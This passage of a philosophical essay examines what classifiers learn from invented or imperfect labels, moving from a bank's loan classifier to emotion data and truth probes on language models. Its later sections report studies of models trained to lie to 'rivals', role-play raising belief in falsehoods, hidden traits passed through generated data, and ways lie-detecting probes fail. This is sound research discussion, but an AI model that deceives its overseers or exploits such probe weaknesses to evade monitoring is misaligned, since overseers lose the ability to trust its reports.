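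Suppose most bankers wrongly think bitcoin speculators are risky. An invented speculator with an otherwise ordinary file is low risk if we fill the gaps from the real world, but high risk if we fill them from what bankers believe. Pat wrote the files to help predict what real borrowers will do, which is a good reason to fill the gaps from the real world, though a novelist could reasonably rely on readers' beliefs. Given Pat's stipulations, the judge's level of risk then depends on how people like him actually fare.

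### How people with the same file would fare

Suppose Pat invents a waiter whose file matches those of 1,000 real applicants, 300 of whom defaulted. Their default rate doesn't depend on what Pat thinks, but it also doesn't settle whether this waiter would have defaulted. Lewis held that when either outcome could have happened, neither "he would default" nor "he would not default" is true. Robert Stalnaker, who developed a rival theory of such conditionals, held that one of them must be true, but that it may be indeterminate which. On either view, Cappelen and Dever seem to be right about a label meant to record an individual outcome.

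Invented labels can still be wrong as a group. If Pat invents 100 such waiters and has 80 of them default, the group misrepresents how often waiters default, even though no single label in it is false. A single "high risk" label can also be wrong, because it describes a person's chance of defaulting rather than the outcome. If the bank counts anyone with a chance above 50% as high risk, a waiter with a 30% chance is low risk, and Pat's "high risk" label is the same kind of mistake as the labels on A, B and C.

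The default rate we assign to a real waiter depends on how we group people. Waiters with heavy debts might default 30% of the time, but those who have also moved recently might default 45% of the time, and some further detail could always change the figure again. An invented waiter has no details beyond the file, so the natural group is everyone with exactly that file. The rate in that group can still change from year to year, for instance if a recession closes restaurants. Pat's label can therefore be right or wrong only for a particular population and period, which the bank's plans for the classifier may specify.

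A file that no real applicant has ever submitted is a harder case. There can still be a fact about whether such an applicant would repay, because the bank could lend to some people who fit the description and see what happens. A trainee beekeeper with a small inheritance is therefore a case of ordinary underdetermination. But the surgeon mentioned earlier, with eleven addresses in a year and no bank account, might be a fraudster, a refugee or the victim of a typing error. These people would fare differently, so it is plausible that there is no independent fact about whether an applicant with the surgeon's file would repay.

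Pat invented files to fill gaps in the bank's lending history. Pat's labels are most useful in those gaps but hardest to check there, because that is where the bank has the fewest real applicants for comparison.

### What invented files do to the learned function

Suppose real applicants with a certain file default 30% of the time, and Pat marks 80% of the invented applicants with that file "high risk". If a quarter of the training cases with that file are invented, the best output for it is

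0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.425

More generally, let m(x) be the share of cases with file x that are invented, c(x) the share of those that Pat marks "high risk", and q(x) the share of real applicants with that file who default. If the labels on the real files are correct, the classifier learns

p(x) = (1 − m(x))q(x) + m(x)c(x)

This is the earlier formula for labelling errors, with a = mc and b = m(1 − c). In the example, the invented files have the same effect as coders who mark 20% of the applicants who repay as defaulters and miss 5% of those who default. The two error rates sum to m. When every case with a certain file is invented, m is 1, and the labels contain no information about real defaults beyond whatever Pat knows. The classifier then gives the file 0.8, which is Pat's opinion.

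The classifier's output for each kind of file depends on the share of that kind that is invented, not the share in the whole training set. Suppose a quarter of the bank's files are invented, but Pat concentrated on beekeepers, so there are 90 invented beekeepers and only 10 real ones. If the rates for beekeepers are also 30% for real files and 80% for invented ones, the classifier learns 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75, and the bank rejects them. With these rates, the output passes 0.5 when more than 40% of the beekeeper files are invented.

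Pat could arrive at the 80% figure without any false belief about borrowers. Suppose that one real applicant in ten defaults, and that 27% of defaulters and 7% of other applicants have a certain kind of file. Among 1,000 applicants, 27 defaulters and 63 others have it, so the default rate for such files is 30%. Pat knows all this and invents 100 defaulters and 100 people who repay, giving this kind of file to 27 of the defaulters and 7 of the others. Now 27 of the 34 people with such files are defaulters, or about 79%. Every file is realistic and every label agrees with Pat's stipulation, but the classifier learns too high a rate because Pat invented as many defaulters as people who repay.

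The bank can correct this if it kept track of which files Pat invented. It would count each invented defaulter as 0.2 of a case and each invented repayer as 1.8, which restores the real proportion of one to nine. The weighted total for this kind of file is then 5.4 defaulters out of 18, or 30% again. Weighting of this kind would not help if Pat were wrong about what defaulters' files look like.

### Statements about places that don't exist

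We could give an invented case a third label instead of one of the usual two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tried this with probes, small classifiers that take in a language model's internal activations. They generated names by chaining letter sequences that are common in real names, and used them in statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled these statements "neither" and ordinary statements "true" or "false".

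Across 16 language models, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even though the probes could abstain. Probes trained with all three labels did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concluded that the models' activations contain a third kind of signal, distinct from those for truth and falsehood.

It is less clear what that signal stands for. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define a statement as "neither" when what the model has learned doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation, so a true statement about a real village the model had never encountered would also be "neither". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) accordingly treats the label as a sign of suspended belief. Suspended belief differs from there being no fact, much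 as underdetermination differs from indeterminacy. The statement about Staakess can't show which of the two the signal stands for, because there is no such city and the model has learned nothing about it. The signal could also stand for "contains a strange name", which fits the training labels too. True statements about obscure real places would help to separate these possibilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further checking as substitutes for things that models haven't learned.

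Even the label "neither" involves a choice. The dataset also applies it to negated statements, such as one that Staakess is not located in Marbate. On Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, this statement can be read as true because no such city exists. P. F. Strawson held that a sentence presupposing something that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. The dataset's labels match Strawson's view, so a probe trained on them learns to classify such statements as neither.

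The bank could similarly mark Pat's invented files "neither". This would avoid teaching the classifier Pat's opinions, but it would defeat the purpose of the files, which was to supply more examples of people who default and people who don't.

### Relabelling made-up statements as true

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how deliberately mislabelling invented cases affects probes on 21 language models. They used the same kind of made-up statements, along with statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled either the made-up or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and tested it on real truths that weren't in its training data.

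A true statement counted as withdrawn if the original probe had classified it as true and the retrained one did not. The median share withdrawn was below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for the meanings of words. In another version of the experiment, the researchers put 100 of the invented statements into a prompt and asked the language model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The median share withdrawn then reached 51% to 67%.

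These two results are hard to compare. In the prompting version, the language model processes the invented statements and its answers change. In the other version, only the probe's labels and parameters change. The low figures therefore show that a probe can learn to accept many invented statements without rejecting many true statements, but not that the language model's own judgements would stay the same after new training or new information.

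After Dies and colleagues relabelled made-up statements about words as true, the retrained probes withdrew 4.1% of the real truths across all models and accepted another 10.9% that the original probes had rejected. In total, 15% of the verdicts changed. As a control, they labelled random activations as true, and the retrained probes withdrew 3.9% of the truths about words. The made-up statements therefore caused hardly more withdrawals than random noise did.

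The choice of probe strongly affects the results. A simpler probe, which compares the average activations for true and false statements, withdrew 12.3% of the truths about words after the made-up statements were relabelled, and 73.3% after the random activations were relabelled. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe, since a batch of unusual cases can shift an average a long way. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the low figures depend on the better probe as well as on the language models. An earlier version of the study, with 16 models, reported that retrained probes withdrew 32.7% of the truths about words.

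These results also can't show whether a retrained probe tracks "true" or "true or made up". Every real truth has both properties, so a probe that had switched completely to the second could still give the same verdicts on real truths. To tell which it tracks, we would have to test it on new made-up statements. We would also have to test it on real falsehoods, in case it had started to accept anything that sounds like a fact. Similarly, if the bank adds Pat's invented files and its verdicts on real applicants don't change, the classifier may still have learned "high risk, or fits Pat's idea of a risky person".

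### Actors who perform emotions

Many emotion classifiers learn from cases invented in a different sense. A researcher asks an actor to look or sound angry, records the performance and labels it "angry". *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* explains that developers of face-reading software have mainly aimed for high accuracy on intense, stereotypical expressions by carefully instructed actors.

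Unlike Pat's labels, these have a record behind them, because the actor was instructed to show anger, but the actor usually isn't angry. The label is correct if it means that the researcher asked for anger. It is also correct if it means that the performance looks angry, unless the actor performed badly. If it means that the person feels angry, it is probably false. An employer who uses the classifier to find out how customers feel needs this last meaning, but the training data gives no way to distinguish it from the others.

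Recordings of people who aren't acting offer a partial test. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* tested programs on posed faces and on spontaneous reactions to events meant to cause an emotion. The programs identified between 48% and 62% of the expressions correctly, while people identified 72%. The two best programs came close to human performance on posed faces, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

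Part of the programs' drop in performance on spontaneous expressions probably comes from the faces, which may be less expressive, so the drop alone doesn't establish that the programs had learned to recognise acting. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, human observers also recognised posed expressions better on average, and judged them more intense but less natural. The software and the observers tended to confuse the same emotions.

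Labels for spontaneous expressions can also record an intended emotion instead of the one the person felt. Suppose a researcher shows someone a film that is meant to be disgusting and labels the person's face "disgusted". If the film amuses them, a classifier that correctly outputs "amused" will be marked wrong. A lower score on spontaneous expressions may therefore partly reflect mistakes in the labels.

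The evidence on speech is similar. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes that most systems learn from controlled recordings, often of actors, whereas everyday speech is noisier and mostly neutral or only weakly emotional. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tried methods that adjust a trained classifier to new recordings without new labels. They improved results only minimally when classifiers moved from scripted to "natural" speech, which consisted of improvised scenes and was therefore still a kind of performance.

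Acted collections often contain very few actors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained seven published designs in two ways, one with the same actors in the training and test recordings and the other with only new actors in the test recordings. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower with new actors. On a collection with four speakers, one network's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 29.6%, where guessing would give 14.3%. The smallest drop was for a design that used wav2vec2, a network already trained on a large amount of other speech.

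Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that many of these networks mostly learned who was speaking. That can't be the full explanation, because each actor in these small collections performed every emotion, so a speaker's identity alone wouldn't reveal the label. The networks more likely learned how each actor performs anger. Some of the drop may also have come from altered copies of the same recordings, which several of the published procedures allowed into both the training and test sets. With only four speakers, the tracked property could be close to "sounds like the first, second, third or fourth actor's anger". This disjunctive property arises without any wrong labels, at least if the labels are about what the researcher asked for.

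### Examples written by language models

A bank can now have a language model invent and label thousands of applicant files in the time Pat takes to write a few. The formula for the learned function stays the same, except that the language model's rate replaces Pat's. If the language model marks 80% of invented waiters "high risk", then regardless of what real waiters do, training on more of its files moves the classifier's estimate for waiters closer to 80%.

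In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), Li, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on text that a language model had written to fit given labels. These classifiers generally did worse than ones trained on real text, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective tasks, such as detecting humour. Predicting loan default is less subjective, because a real borrower either repays or doesn't. But a language model that invents a borrower has to rely on what it has learned about borrowers, including common prejudices.

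Generated examples can also carry information that readers can't see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these sequences, and it also came to prefer owls, although the sequences never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, so it may not apply to a small loan classifier that starts with random parameters. But it does show that inspecting invented files one by one doesn't always reveal what a network will learn from them.

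The bank could ask a second language model to check the first one's labels, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the two might make the same mistakes. Comparing the labels with the repayment records of real waiters would be a much better test. For profiles that no real borrower has had, the bank would have to lend to some people who fit them and wait to see whether they repay.

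## A test case: what truth probes measure

A truth probe is meant to detect, from a language model's activations, whether a statement is true. Even when every training label is correct, the probe may track something else. Researchers can test for this quickly because they can write as many new sentences as they like whose truth they already know, whereas a bank may wait years to find out whether an applicant was a bad risk.

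### Making a probe

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe the usual way to train a truth probe. Researchers label statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the language model and record the activations of one of the model's layers at the last word. They use the last word because information in these models only flows from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at "Tripoli" can't depend on "Libya". They then train the probe to predict the labels from these activations alone.

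Most truth probes are linear. They are logistic regressions like the bank's, with activations in place of the entries on a form. If h is the list of activations, with their averages subtracted, and w is the list of weights, the probe gives the statement the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where w·h is the weighted total. Researchers call w a "truth direction".

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement scores above every false one, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means the order is reversed.

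Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the same labels well, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe could also track the plausibility the model assigns to a sentence, or the answer the model's instructions call for. On simple statements about cities and chemical elements, all of these nearly always agree with truth.

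### Sentences containing "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested one of these rivals on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. After training on other topics, their probes, which were small neural networks, classified between 81% and 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only between 53% and 60%.

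They also tried a 2022 method by Collin Burns and others that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't close to 0.5. The resulting probes met these requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and most had learned which sentences contained a negation. The requirements can't single out truth, because the probabilities of any property and its absence add up to 1.

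Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model represents. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, and you make good forecasts by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on his tips, but he doesn't believe your forecasts or use them when he buys shares. They borrow three conditions from Harding (2023) for an activation pattern to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

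Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the failure on negated sentences came from the language model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much more capable model. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern, Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and the AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

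This is a good answer on negation, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. It doesn't rule out the other properties the probe might be detecting. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but it is also commonly believed, plausible and acceptable to scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would pass the same test.

A probe's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, and only probes from the middle layers onwards did well. The early probes may have detected that a city and a country belong together, which makes an affirmative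 sentence true and a negated one false. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so their result probably had more to do with the model's ability than with the choice of layer.

A probe that passes the negation test can still fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on similar sentences with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on the five-city sentences had 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the five-city sentences that the two-city probe missed.

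### Why a model would separate true from false

A language model learns to predict text, much of it false, so it isn't obvious why its activations should separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because false statements tend to occur together. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the next sentence is more likely to say that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first statement as false can therefore predict the next one better.

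They tested this idea on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each training example consisted of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a fixed share of examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If that share is 80%, a network that ignores the first attribute can at best give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% every time. A network that checks the first attribute can give the correct second one a probability of nearly 100% when the first is correct and nearly 0% when it is wrong.

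The small transformers learned to make this check, but they memorised the facts first. In one experiment, where 99% of the examples were correct, they learned the attributes within 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how the separation arises in a simplified version. The network subtracts the attribute in the example from the one it memorised. If the two match, they partly cancel, which leaves a shorter activation vector. The next step rescales all the vectors to the same length, which makes true and false examples linearly separable.

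In this account, the "true" attribute is whichever one appears most often with the subject in the training data. If most of the training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia, this mechanism would put "Sydney" on the true side. The account therefore explains how a model could learn to separate widely repeated claims from unusual ones, a distinction that matches truth only where the text is mostly right.

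The evidence from real text is mixed. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled about 2% of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But under this kind of labelling scheme, an event is false if the article presents it as not having happened, so a meeting accurately reported as cancelled would count as false. The results from Llama-3-8B are more convincing. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Pushing its activations along the truth direction made the correct answer more likely even after false sentences, which suggests that the model uses this direction and so meets the second of Harding's conditions. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to arise, and probably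 not the only one.

### A game with two names for the same labels

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game to separate the true answer from the answer the task calls for. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the person asking for it is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
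|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so neither property corresponds to a particular letter. Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on the game by rewarding it for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. After training, it gave a false answer in every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated.

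Suppose we fit a truth probe using only the ally trials. This is a natural choice, because people who want to catch a model lying may have no confirmed lies to train on. In these trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Whether we label the trials by the bit or by the prescribed answer, we get the same list of 0s and 1s, so training produces the same probe.

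On the rival trials, the ally-only probe's AUROC for truth at the model's final layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the low AUROC for truth doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

For rival trials, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Suppose the probe scores two rival trials where the bit is 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two where it is 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. If we pair each trial where the bit is 1 with each trial where it is 0, the AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which the trial with bit 1 scores higher. Only one of the four pairs meets this condition (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. A rival should hear 1 when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the share of pairs in which the trial with bit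 0 scores higher. The other three pairs meet this condition, so the AUROC is 0.75. Every pair counts towards one figure or the other, and a tie counts half towards each.

Jayabahu then fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled by the secret bit. On the rival trials, this mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs. The truth could therefore still be recovered from the activations on which the ally-only probe had scored 0.006.

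The mixed probe is linear, so it couldn't have computed the bit for both allies and rivals from the prescribed answer and the asker's identity. It has a single weight for the prescribed answer, so changing that answer from 0 to 1 moves the score in the same direction for both groups. To follow the bit, the score would have to go up for allies and down for rivals. But Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's AUROC on new ally trials, so the published results don't confirm that the probe worked for both groups.

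The comparison has other limits. The mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe had about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal numbers. The main results come from one simple game whose prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may have read the bit as copied from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. But none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version reliably lied to rivals.

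It is also unclear whether the model uses what the mixed probe detects. Pushing Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A stronger push had more effect on another model, but it may only have biased that model towards answering "1".

Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow on new cases. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials perfectly by truth at some earlier layers. In the final layer, it may have followed the answer Gemma was about to give rather than the prescribed answer. Since Gemma almost never departed from the prescribed answer, the trials can't distinguish these possibilities.

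The coder's-intention and shared-property readings differ on what the ally-only probe is about. On the coder's-intention reading, if the person labelling the trials means to mark the secret bit, the probe is about the bit and ranks rival trials almost exactly backwards. If a colleague fits an identical probe but means to mark the prescribed answer, the colleague's probe is about that answer and ranks nearly all rival trials correctly. On the shared-property reading, both probes are about the same property, but the reading can't determine which one, because every ally trial labelled 1 has both properties.

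Jayabahu also found that two probes can agree on ally trials but differ greatly on rival trials. Llama-3.1-8B played a simpler version of the game under various instructions to deceive rivals. For one set of instructions, a probe fitted under those instructions and a probe fitted under different ones both classified every test ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. A researcher who fits a new probe for each set of instructions could therefore mistake a difference between probes for a change in what the model represents.

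### Playing a character

When Dies and colleagues relabelled fictional statements as true, they changed the probe's training but not the language model. Role-play instead changes what the model says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They compared falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on similar topics the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them can't be due to truth.

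On the researchers' scale, 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. After they trained the model on 300 answers in character, the scores for falsehoods that the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own answer and then asked whether it was sure, the model defended the claim only 14% of the time.

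Other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive method of teaching the model a character raised the scores by 0.124, and the model then defended 62% of the claims. The researchers also trained a model on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Its scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended 56% of its false claims across a range of topics. The model trained on 300 answers was more likely to defend a claim when challenged if the claim had a higher probe score. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it suggests that the probe detects something related to whether the model will defend a claim.

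However, role-play generally lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those the character would have rejected. The truth probe might therefore partly track what the character would say. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another probe to separate the two kinds of falsehood and compared its direction with the truth direction. The cosine between them was −0.003, meaning the directions were almost exactly at right angles.

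This shows that the truth probe isn't simply a probe for the beliefs of a past era, but it is weaker evidence that the two probes are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and scores along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the activations tend to vary along both at once. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their truth probe may follow how coherent or likely a statement is.

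### Rivals that remain

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests three properties that a probe might measure instead of truth, including likelihood. In the likelihood test, the prompt rewards false answers and gives examples of them, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In another test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief about a sum. A test of compliance asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

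Each of the eight methods from earlier work failed at least one test. Most did worst on compliance, where nearly all the AUROCs were between 0.03 and 0.39. The only probe that did well on compliance (0.956) scored 0.000 on the test of private beliefs.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts and on cases where the instructions required a wrong answer. Adding the right conflicting cases clearly helped. The probe scored 1.000 on all three tests and 0.976 on a separate test with characters such as a flat-earther, where the true and false answers both followed the same instructions to play the character.

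A method that passes all three tests can still fail. One earlier method applies a probe to the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" With Gemma 4 31B, it did almost perfectly on likelihood, private belief and compliance, but scored 0.171 on the test with characters. Some other property must have caused the failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are many more such properties, including some that could make their own probe fail.

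A truth probe may also be measuring the model's opinion of its own answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked them whether their answers were correct. Lu fitted probes to separate right answers from wrong ones in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed above right answers that it confidently rejected, with AUROCs for this order between 0.567 and 0.874.

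Lu's result weakens the common argument that success on a new subject is evidence a probe has found truth, because the model's assessment of its own answers also carries over between subjects. Lu chose questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the result doesn't show how often this kind of conflict occurs in ordinary use.

Adding a labelled example excludes only the properties that would give that example the wrong label. Negated sentences exclude "true and contains no negation", and Jayabahu's rival trials exclude the prescribed answer, but neither excludes "true and commonly believed". Researchers could exclude that property by adding truths that few people believe. They can't exclude "believed by the people who wrote the labels" in the same way, because they would need a true statement that those people had labelled true without believing it. This property agrees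 with every label except clerical errors, much as the human simulator agrees with people's judgements about the diamond. It could differ from truth on statements that nobody has yet been able to check, where a truth probe would be most useful.

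## Reference fixed by function, by use, or left indeterminate

When several properties fit all the labels people can supply, we can still ask what the classifier is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation by holding that a state represents the condition it has the function of carrying information about, and misrepresents if it occurs without that condition.

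This allows for errors without requiring Dretske's perfect indicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains Ruth Millikan's version with beavers, which slap their tails on the water to make nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger. It would still mean danger if most splashes were false alarms, since dives after false alarms only waste energy and don't explain why beavers still respond to splashes.

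### What training selects for

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) counts learning from feedback, along with natural selection, as a source of functions. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes what seems to be an example in AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside the network may come to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, parameter settings that let the pattern produce the output "panda" tend to persist through later adjustments. A teleosemanticist could conclude that the pattern has the function of indicating pandas.

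Training the loan classifier keeps the settings whose outputs agree with the labels. If Pat wrote the labels, is the output's function to indicate high risk or Pat's verdict?

The best argument for Pat's verdict is that matching a mistaken label helps settings survive training, whereas false alarms don't aid survival in nature. The loss counts A's wrong label like any other, so A's actual risk makes no difference to which settings survive. If a state's function is whatever explains its survival, then the output's function is to indicate the label. This fits a textbook definition that Butlin quotes, in which some unknown function generated the training outputs and learning is the search for a function that approximates it. At this bank, the unknown function is Pat's labelling, including any prejudices.

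The best argument that the classifier refers to high risk starts from the training program's function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan suggests that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A locksmith's machine copies an old key, including its scratches, but the new key's function is to open the door. Likewise, the bank runs its training program to produce detectors of risky borrowers, so detecting them is the classifier's function even if the labels were flawed. Selection can also continue after training. If the bank tries three classifiers and keeps the one that most reduces its losses, real defaults help explain why that one is still in use.

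The training history alone favours Pat's verdict. The case for high risk depends on why the bank ran the training or on how the classifier performed later, and a newly trained classifier has no performance record yet.

### Cues and consequences

Even with perfect labels, there can be rival descriptions of what a classifier refers to. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round, usually a peach, is nearby, and makes the creature eat it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 of these things are peaches, each providing 5 units of benefit, and 10 are balls, each doing 1 unit of harm. If we describe the mechanism as a peach detector, it has 90 successes and 10 false alarms, for a net benefit of 450 − 10 = 440. If we describe it as a detector of orange round things, it has 100 successes worth 4.4 each on average,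 which is also 440. Martínez shows that the totals match in general, so we can't choose between the descriptions by comparing the benefit to the creature.

In Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics, a state refers to the feature that triggers it, while in Millikan's it refers to the condition under which acting on it succeeds. For the bank's classifier, the feature is frequent moves and the condition is likely default. Suppose the bank rejects 1,000 applicants with high scores, all of whom move often and 800 of whom are likely to default. Rejecting a likely defaulter saves the bank 1,000 on average, and rejecting anyone else costs it 200 in lost interest. If a high score means "moves often", every high score is true, and rejecting an applicant with a true score saves the bank 760 on average. If it means "likely to default", 80% of high scores are true, and rejecting an applicant with a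 true score saves 1,000 on average.

Millikan's approach tends to put too much into what a state means, and Neander's too little. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory, a male hoverfly chasing an infertile female would be misrepresenting her, because only fertile females helped his ancestors to reproduce. Similarly, rejecting a likely defaulter saves the bank money only if the applicant would have accepted the loan and nobody else would have repaid it, so the score might have to mean that those conditions hold too. On Neander's approach, the immediate trigger of the high score is a number typed into a box, so the score would be true of anyone with that number on their form, even if the number was a typing error.

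### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that content in AI systems is determined by functions that come partly from people's purposes. An AI system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if its training only involved predicting the next word. Likewise, the bank uses the loan classifier to detect risky borrowers, so that is its function despite Pat's mistakes.

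Nobody designs the individual parts of a trained network, and the philosopher C. Hurshman concluded in 2024 that such parts have no functions derived from intentions. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it survive by forming them. In general, a part has the function of doing F if it contributes to the whole system's function by doing F.

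This gives an attractive description of a proxy that nobody noticed. Suppose that some units in the loan network become active whenever a file lists more than three moves, and that this helps the network detect risky borrowers. The units then have the function of carrying information about frequent moves, and they correctly indicate that the bridge engineer has moved often. The final output has the function of carrying information about risk, and the 0.8 it gives her on the basis of those moves is wrong.

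The account has more trouble with a proxy that only does harm. Suppose the coders were prejudiced against bitcoin speculators, so other units respond to speculators and raise their scores, although speculators are no riskier than anyone else. These units don't help detect risk, so they seem to have no deployment function and therefore no content. Yet an engineer investigating why the bank was rejecting safe speculators would naturally say that the units represent speculators. The paper defends deployment functions partly by arguing that researchers attribute contents to predict failures and reduce bad behaviour. That aim seems to support giving these units content too, and training history can supply it, since training preserved these units because they correlated with being a speculator.

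Reference is a little harder to secure if it depends on the function a network is deployed for than if it depends on the coder's intention. If a fault had shuffled all of Pat's labels, the bank might still deploy the network to detect risk, but its output would carry no information about risk and so couldn't help detect it. The network would be like a thermometer with no mercury, which is for measuring temperature but doesn't represent any temperature.

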